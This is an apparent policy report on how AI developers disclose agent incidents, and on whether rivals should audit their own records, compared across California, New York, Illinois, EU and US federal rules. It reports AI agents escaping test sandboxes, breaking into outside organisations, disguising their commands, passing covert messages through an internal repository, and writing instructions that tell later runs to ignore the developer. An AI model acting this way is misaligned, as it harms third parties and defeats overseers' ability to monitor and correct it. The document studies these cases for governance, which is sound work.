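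In the worked example, p was 0.31 before the search, so about 40 of 130 companies that had seen a disclosure would have an incident. An audit with an s of 0.75 misses a quarter of incidents, so about 10 of those 40 would search and find nothing, as would the 90 companies without an incident. A company with a clean result therefore has a 10 in 100 chance of having an incident, the same as before the rival's disclosure.

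### Whether audits discourage disclosure

If every disclosure sets off expensive investigations, companies may disclose less. OpenAI may not have been legally required to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, examined one reporting law and found that the break-in clearly fell outside three of the law's four incident categories and might not meet every element of the fourth. Anthropic's search, and Irregular's after it, might never have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet, although Hugging Face's own announcement made that difficult.

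The pressure so far has fallen on companies that disclosed incidents. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and, according to The Irish Times, demanded that they pause development. He did not address the letter to Google (Sanders, 2026), which had known about its own break-ins for about two weeks but had said nothing. Other companies might have concluded that Google had done better by staying silent.

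Audits at other companies create a different incentive. The company that disclosed has already searched its records, or is doing so, and the new costs fall on its rivals, which it might even welcome. Companies that would have preferred everyone to stay silent have a reason to object, which could matter if they share a vendor or hope for similar discretion in return.

One disclosure can also make the next one easier. Some security specialists think the publicity around OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. This is their interpretation, and Anthropic has not given it as a motive. But it fits the order of events and suggests that asking every developer the same questions would discourage disclosure less than questioning only those that have come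 forward.

### A norm, a duty to answer or a mandatory audit

Society could leave these audits to a voluntary norm, require companies to say whether they have checked, or require the audit itself.

#### A voluntary norm

Anthropic's appeal relied on a norm of this kind. A company can act on it immediately and choose a search that fits its own systems. But no developer appears to have announced an audit of its records in response. A few days later, in a 4 August post, OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside tests, including isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. These changes are worthwhile for future tests, but they don't include a search of old transcripts. OpenAI was also examining past activity, but it had started that review because of its own incident.

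A norm may be too weak because a developer whose agent breaks into another organisation bears only part of the damage. If the company counts just 30% of the harm as its own, H falls from 10C to 3C and its threshold for auditing rises from 0.13 to 0.44. With a p of 0.31, it will decide not to audit, even though the total benefit to everyone would far exceed the audit's cost. A company that cares about its reputation or its victims will count more of the harm, but outsiders can't rely on every company doing so.

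#### A duty to answer

A duty to answer would require a developer to state whether it had searched for the type of failure another company had disclosed. It could reply that it hadn't and explain why. If the failure involved a vendor the developer had never used, a one-paragraph reply might be enough.

A regulator could ask every frontier developer the questions in Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's (2026) letter to Meta. She asked whether Meta was confident that it had identified the full extent of its model's unauthorised access. She also asked whether any Meta model had previously reached the internet or an outside system without authorisation, and if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. The regulator would also need to ask, as the NRC did about reactor heads, which records the company had examined and whether its method could have detected the fault.

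Casar's letters to Anthropic show what happens without enforcement. In September he was still asking what the July search had covered. He also complained that Anthropic's reply did not address how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. A letter from a member of Congress can embarrass a company but can't oblige it to answer. An enforceable duty would need a deadline and a penalty for false or evasive replies.

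Even then, a company could answer truthfully after a poor search, but readers could see that the search was poor. The duty would also show which developers have looked and which haven't, which is now the largest gap in public knowledge. It would cost little, judging by the NRC's estimate for its own, more demanding questions.

#### A mandatory audit

A mandatory audit would reach companies that prefer not to look for incidents of their own. Some lawmakers already want outside audits of AI developers in general. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes such audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). An audit triggered by a rival's incident would need a narrower order, issued quickly, and someone would have to decide its scope. An order written on 22 July might well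 have named Artifactory, and Anthropic could have complied in full without finding any of its break-ins.

Auditors also need freedom to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports but would redact confidential information.

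One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also remove people who could recognise the same fault at both companies. A mandatory audit scheme with this rule would need another way to pass on a warning like Irregular's.

A forced audit may also be shallow, as the study of car recalls suggests, and a small developer would find it harder to pay for one. Forced audits are easiest to justify where a known fault connects a definite group of companies, as it did Irregular's customers in late July. The question was precise, the vendor could list the affected tests, and the chance of finding something was far higher than for a developer chosen at random. A regulator could reasonably have ordered each customer to check all of those tests and notify any victims by a fixed date. For developers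 whose only connection to a disclosed incident is that they build similar models, that chance is lower and much less certain, so a duty to answer is more proportionate.

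## What reporting laws and government guidance require

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents to a public authority. The US federal government has issued a demand and some voluntary guidance, and is designing a reporting process. None of these requires a developer to search its records because a competitor has had an incident.

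*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting (a formal notification to a designated government body) from information sharing (a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society). The laws mostly deal with reporting. Another developer benefits from a report only if the authority that receives it shares some of the information.

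### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

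There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

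A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. On the most natural reading, a model could break into a company and cause $900 million in damage without the incident falling into the second category.

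Only the attorney general can sue over a failure to report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but this provision sets no penalty for them.

The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. The state may forward them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets and security. Other developers are not among the named recipients.

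The state must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rivals may learn something from these summaries, but slowly. An incident that the state reviews in January 2027 would normally first appear in the January 2028 summary, and a vendor's faulty test could stay in use until then.

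SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to investigate. This protection does not cover warnings to competitors.

A developer could, however, create its own duty to audit. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. If a company's framework promised to search its records after a relevant incident at another company, it would have to carry out that search. SB 53 doesn't require frameworks to include such a promise.

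### Why officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

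Three of the four categories clearly don't apply, because nobody was reported hurt and the damage did not approach $1 billion. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident therefore depends on the fourth category, which requires no injury. LawAI reached a similar conclusion.

California's SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so an agent that deceived OpenAI during it would not fall under the exclusion simply because a test was in progress. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

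It is harder to judge whether the agents met the rest of the definition. Exploiting a software flaw to leave a sandbox subverts a control, but it isn't necessarily deceptive. Some agents disguised which commands they ran, which is better evidence of deception. But the cases the outside researchers found were small and easy to spot, so it is less clear that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not explain how to measure such an increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has anything to report.

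Snow's conclusion was reasonable given what was public when he spoke, 16 days before the researchers published those findings. The case for a report has since become stronger, but it is still not clear. According to Mission Local, the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models also fell outside SB 53.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports would not show whether developers are complying, because they might have had no qualifying incidents or might have interpreted the incident categories narrowly.

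Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The required review does not include the definition that mattered here, that of a critical safety incident. This built-in updating process is narrower than Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson's response to criticism suggests, which was that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

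Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits of developers' safety practices. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack.

### New York and Illinois

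New York and Illinois use California's four categories and its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reported that Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July. That was 15 days before OpenAI's disclosure, so lawmakers wrote all three laws without knowing about the summer's break-ins.

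| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
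| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Reports available under public records law | No | No | No |
| First anonymised summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The New York and Illinois laws improve on California's mainly in when the deadline starts. In late May, an OpenAI team saw the agents' unauthorised messages but did not escalate the matter. If that had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have argued under California's wording that it had not yet "discovered" one. In New York or Illinois, the deadline would have started if the company already had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, even if no manager had drawn that conclusion.

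Neither state requires its officials to pass reports to other developers. New York's office may send them to other government bodies, and Illinois's summary may not appear until two years after the incident. However, the New York State Senate gave the office the power to consider further reporting or publication rules, including rules on information about incidents and on sharing plans and protocols. The office could use this power to create a way of warning other developers without a new law, but it isn't required to.

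Both states will also require large developers to register and name three contacts responsible for receiving official inquiries. After an incident at one company, the New York office would therefore know whom to ask at the others, but the responsibility to receive inquiries does not itself create a duty to answer them.

Illinois will require an outside audit each year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the requirements for its safety framework, including those on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for this and publish the report with appropriate redactions. The law does not require auditors to search old transcripts for break-ins, nor does it require an extra audit after an incident at a competitor. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed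 its framework even if its old transcripts contained a break-in that nobody had noticed.

The state laws also place no duty on an evaluation vendor that has not trained a frontier model itself. Irregular could have recognised the same fault in tests of several companies' models without having to report it. A vendor or victim may report through the public channel, but officials don't have to review those reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model may not be able to observe what happens when others run it. The paper also argues that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and suggests making reporting less burdensome.

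### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to document serious incidents. Providers must report relevant information about these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws.

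An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights

This threshold is lower than those in the American states. It has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion, and the last category could include the exposure of personal data.

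The accompanying Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has not committed to these deadlines, though it must still comply with the Act.

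Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

It is unclear how far the Act covers an unreleased model. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model, but GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part. It is also unclear whether a test that OpenAI's staff meant to isolate, but that reached the internet, counts as testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, but this does not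 show that it was legally obliged to.

The brief also finds that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons among developers. The AI Office may therefore know about a fault that affects several companies without other developers learning of it. GovAI recommends changing both the European and American rules.

### The Commission's information requests

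The Commission can question a developer without waiting for an incident report. From late August 2026, after incidents at some companies had become public, it sent information requests to several developers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. A formal request must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

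Congressman Casar had no such power when he wrote to Anthropic. The Commission can also question a company that has disclosed nothing. This comes close to the duty to answer discussed in the previous section, except that the Commission has to decide to ask each time, so an incident at one developer does not automatically oblige the others to respond.

What a company must disclose depends on how the request is worded. If the Commission asked only about known incidents, a company that had never searched its records could truthfully report none. If the Commission also asked which records the company had searched and how, as the NRC did, the company would have to admit that it had not looked. It might then decide to search before the deadline, although Article 91 covers requests for information and does not in itself require a new audit.

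Companies that receive a request also learn from the questions. If the regulator asked about internet access from supposedly offline tests, they would learn of a specific fault to check for, even if the regulator did not name the company where it had occurred. But only the companies that the Commission writes to learn this way. The Commission does not appear to have published their answers, so the public has so far learned little from the requests about which developers have searched their archives.

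### The US federal position

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic reported the false police tip and other cases, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times. Hoefer writes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in its statement that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm.

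Neither account cites a statute, regulation or executive order that creates this duty, or a penalty for ignoring it. A White House unit normally needs authority from Congress to impose an enforceable duty on private companies. Without a stated legal basis, the announcement is better understood as a political demand than as a law. Companies still have reason to comply, since the same administration influences federal contracts and AI policy. But a victim could not confidently rely on the announcement in court, and it would not require one developer to warn another.

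Hoefer reports that the Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should alert federal officials to breaches and similar incidents. The assignment did not itself require developers to report incidents, and it is unclear whether officials would pass reports on to other companies.

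The voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA followed the next day. They are more detailed than any of the laws on what a developer should do after a control incident. Under these practices, a developer should notify every party whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even those that were not the final target. It should give the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons across the "value chain", which includes model developers, evaluation providers and infrastructure providers, according to the National Law Review. After making any legally required reports, it can voluntarily report incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

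In the Irregular case, this advice would have covered Irregular's other customers, but a developer with no connection to Irregular might not count as part of the chain.

The guidance also recommends checking whether similar agents were involved in an incident or have comparable control failures, which resembles the nuclear industry's extent-of-condition review. The recommendation concerns an organisation responding to its own incident, and does not clearly call on other companies to search their records.

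The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in lawsuits and contracts. It also notes that they do not address legal privilege, which protects certain confidential communications with lawyers, and advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. Companies that do this may find it harder to share a full account with a competitor, because disclosure can weaken the privilege.

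Federal guidance can become binding only through state designation. The three states may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that chose to comply through the designated document would then violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. The October practices are unlikely to be designated because they are voluntary, and Illinois would also require the federal document to mandate outside audits.

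Congress could directly require developers to report incidents or respond to those at other companies, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, appears to have become law by December 2026.

### One break-in under all the instruments

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skill in March 2027. The model reaches the internet, breaks into a small company and copies a few hundred customer records. Nobody is physically hurt, no equipment fails, and the hacked company never notices. The developer finds the transcript in June.

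| Instrument | Must the developer tell anyone? | Does the news go to other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly the AI Office, if the Act covers the model and the incident counts as serious | No |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | The victim, although the demand has no stated legal basis | No |
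| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No, but they recommend telling the victim and invite a report to the government | Possibly, if they are in the same value chain |
| Commission information request | The Commission, if it asks a question that covers the incident | Not directly |

None of these instruments would require another developer to act, even if it learned of the break-in.

In the three states, the developer has nothing to report because the break-in injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would have to report if the agent had falsified its logs to get round the developer's monitoring and this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It would also have to report if the agent had injured a patient by disabling a hospital's computers, provided that this counted as a loss of control. The same weakness in the test environment could have led to any of these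 outcomes, so a rival would have as much reason to check its own tests after the harmless break-in as after a reportable incident.

Under EU law, the developer might have to treat the break-in as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights if the customer records belonged to people in the EU. It could argue that the model was unreleased and that the test fell under the research exclusion. A cautious developer would notify the AI Office anyway, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

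Other laws may apply to the victim. California requires companies to reveal certain data breaches, as KQED notes, but this company doesn't know it has had one. Once the developer tells the company, it may have to notify its customers. The people whose data the agent copied therefore depend on the developer's private message to find out. Of the laws and guidance discussed here, only the Super Intelligence Force's statement and the voluntary federal practices clearly call for such a message.

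If the developer never reads the transcript, no reporting deadline starts under any of the state laws. The Code's deadlines also depend on the developer knowing that its model was involved. The Commission could still ask what the developer had searched, but only if the Commission had thought to include that company and that kind of test in its request.

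## Proposed arrangements for sharing incidents between developers

Under most current laws and guidance, developers report incidents to governments, and competitors may hear nothing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that better rules on sharing information are needed. Companies, researchers and governments have since proposed several arrangements, and a few are already operating.

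*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) offers a way to compare the proposed arrangements. It identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The last choice determines whether a rival company searches its own records.

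### What a report should contain

To share an incident, a company has to describe it in a form that other companies can use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as the data a model learned from; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and cognitive factors, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep this material and provide it on request.

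In one example, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. Nobody could understand that accident from a report that omitted the remote access.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests had causes in at least two of these groups. The open internet connection was a contextual factor, and the models' readiness to treat a real company as part of an exercise was a cognitive one. In its July post, Anthropic described the connection accurately but drew conclusions about the models' reasoning that it later partly withdrew. A rival that relied on those conclusions would have checked its network settings but might not have tested its models.

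Published reports often leave out details a rival would need. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, examined 59 publicly reported agent incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. That figure excludes unpublished incidents, so the typical delay across all incidents is probably longer.

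Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. A shared report should therefore separate the agent's commands and their results from the agent's own explanation of its actions. Matias and Zhang want common standards for analysing incidents, because without them two companies could reach different conclusions from similar transcripts.

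In 2025, Longpre and co-authors proposed a system for reporting flaws that outside researchers find in AI models. Researchers would use a standard report form and have legal protection, and a coordinating body would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. Most reporting systems lack that final step.

### Sharing among companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits this to major risks to national security and public safety, in three categories:

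- weaknesses that could compromise a model, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking and "model autonomy"

A test machine left online fits none of the Forum's examples well, because the fault lies outside the model. But a member could report a model's attack on a real company under the third category. The recipient could then use the report to look for security gaps in its own systems or improve its monitoring, both permitted uses in the Forum's May 2026 issue brief, though it would have no obligation to do so.

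Members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared ways to detect Chinese developers training on their models' outputs, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a business blog post that relays a Bloomberg story.

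Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have said whether they used the agreement for the break-ins of summer 2026. OpenAI says Irregular told it about the Irregular case on 29 July, five days after Anthropic found its own break-ins. This suggests, but does not prove, that no member had warned OpenAI through the Forum by then. The companies' incentives also differed from those in April, when they wanted help as victims of model copying. A company has to expose its own failure to report that its model broke into someone's database.

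Outsiders can't settle the question because the agreement is secret. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* makes the same complaint but also gives the best defence of secrecy, which is that a company's lawyers may approve a message to other laboratories that they would never let it publish. The Forum could keep that advantage and still publish how many warnings members had sent and how many recipients had acted on them.

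Membership is a more serious limit. The Forum's member list does not include xAI, Moonshot AI or Irregular, the evaluation vendor that held records from several members' tests. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers but has not announced a similar plan for evaluation vendors.

A broader exchange is being drafted. On 4 August, members of a technology alliance set up by Nvidia, with more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, participants would report incidents and near misses confidentially, notify affected organisations promptly and analyse the failures together. No single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might publish reusable tests and detection rules that would let developers check their own systems without knowing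 whose incident prompted them.

A confidential exchange still depends on members choosing to contribute. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs thinks near misses will be its most valuable material, because nobody otherwise hears about an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails. Near misses are also less embarrassing to share than break-ins, so companies may be more willing to start with those.

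### A government hub with safe harbour

GovAI would make reporting compulsory. Its policy brief of 18 September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, contains seven recommendations for improving American state laws and the EU's rules. The right-hand column of the table gives a 2026 case for each recommendation to which it would apply.

| GovAI's recommendation | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Anthropic's models exploited misconfigured sandboxes without compromising anything outside |
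| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | An OpenAI model got round its network filters during training |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Agents had administrator rights over the message board before OpenAI copied it |
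| Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours | OpenAI waited at least ten days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Agents in another vendor's test probed Epoch AI's website after Irregular had repaired its own tests |

Unlike GovAI, the Frontier Model Forum wants companies to share near misses through voluntary channels, because a broad reporting duty could bury the serious cases and discourage companies from passing on early warnings. The first worry is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had tens of thousands of cases under investigation in late September, and an agency that received all of them would have trouble finding the few that mattered. The agency could instead ask for a short periodic summary of near misses and a full report only for the most dangerous ones.

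Leaving the reporting of near misses entirely voluntary also has a drawback. In most of Irregular's runs, the models stayed inside the simulation even though the machines were connected to the internet. Anyone who had noticed the connection would have known about the danger before a model broke into anything. Under a voluntary system, Irregular could have fixed the fault without telling anyone, and other vendors would have had no reason to look for the same one.

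The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. New York's and Illinois's laws could create this problem in 2027, because their reporting deadlines start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A rival's warning might supply some of those facts, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not receive it.

#### What a safe harbour would protect

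GovAI's safe harbour responds to the same fear. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), would have protected companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system, and added sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and independent auditors to help detect it. The paper also favours sending information to other developers, who could use it to revise their safety policies and emergency plans.

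A company could confess to a regulator and leave its victims without a remedy. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes, so that victims could still sue using other evidence. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA can record a violation it learns about in some other way. But victims of AI break-ins often have no other evidence. The two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything until it contacted them. A workable safe harbour would therefore require the developer to give victims the basic facts separately, and would let them use those facts in court.

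#### Who else should report

Matias and Zhang, who want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, also object to laws that apply only above a threshold of training computation. They think better measures of risk would be how much autonomy an agent has, where it operates and which tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

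Wider coverage would bring in many more reports, many of them from people with little evidence. Matias and Zhang's answer is infrastructure that makes reporting easier, together with strong standards on conflicts of interest. Their approach would have a clear advantage in a case like Irregular's, because an evaluation vendor is part of the supply chain and could have a duty to report a fault that its customers had not yet discovered.

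The US government has chosen a milder approach. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to create a community where organisations would share lessons from incidents. It also plans a task group on monitoring and containing agents, for organisations that build or evaluate them. NIST has set no deadlines for this work. A rival could learn something at such meetings, but probably long after a faulty test had caused harm.

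### Exchange between governments

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He proposed it at a meeting that followed up on a 21 September declaration, in which leaders from the EU and 20 other countries called for control and international oversight of frontier AI models. Leaders of 11 more countries later endorsed the declaration.

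Participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and test this arrangement before considering a wider framework. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that Wong said participation could remain voluntary. He pointed out that governments and businesses encounter serious failures and near misses as users of AI, and that existing reporting rules may not cover these.

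Participants in a pilot of this kind can share only what they know. Australia did not know about the breach of its Medicare portal until OpenAI reported it. The developers with the transcripts are mostly American, and neither The Straits Times nor CNA names the United States among the participants. Individual agreements with developers could provide some of the missing information. Anthropic has signed one with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response, according to The Straits Times.

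Wong would presumably reply to such criticism that countries should begin with something practical, since he explicitly rejected building an "elaborate new international architecture" at the outset. In at least one case, governments also had news that others lacked, because Google notified authorities about its break-ins but did not confirm them publicly until 18 September. Through a working exchange, that news could have reached other countries, and through them developers, during August.

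Common categories would be useful even if little information flowed at first, because countries could then compare their own records.

### Norms borrowed from software security

When someone finds a flaw in a program, the usual practice is to tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Many published flaws receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Any company can look up whether its own software has a listed flaw, so one organisation's discovery regularly prompts checks at thousands of others.

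OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants comparable norms for AI incidents. He told journalists on 15 October that OpenAI supported creating them through legislation or regulation and eventually making them international, with each government setting its own deadline for notification.

OpenAI had already published its own framework, which it promised in early September after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI had known about the episode but considered it similar to behaviour it had already described.

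OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally include those involving third parties, go on a slower track. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that this track has no fixed timetable.

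The shortest deadlines therefore apply to cases that stay inside OpenAI, while a break-in at another company would usually have no deadline. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't have to. The deadlines also don't cover incidents that nobody has flagged. The oldest of the six cases OpenAI released with the framework dated from October 2025, so it took almost a year to become public.

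Those cases could still help a rival. In one, models used OpenAI's internal Artifactory repository as a message board, passing requests and answers between training samples that should have been separate. Another developer who read this would know to search its own software repositories, because a scan for outside internet addresses would miss such messages. In another case, an unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, and a rival could search its own archive for similar phrases.

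#### Who decides what to publish

OpenAI still decides which of its own incidents to disclose. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI says that its framework favours disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. This is an improvement, but those leaders also work for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

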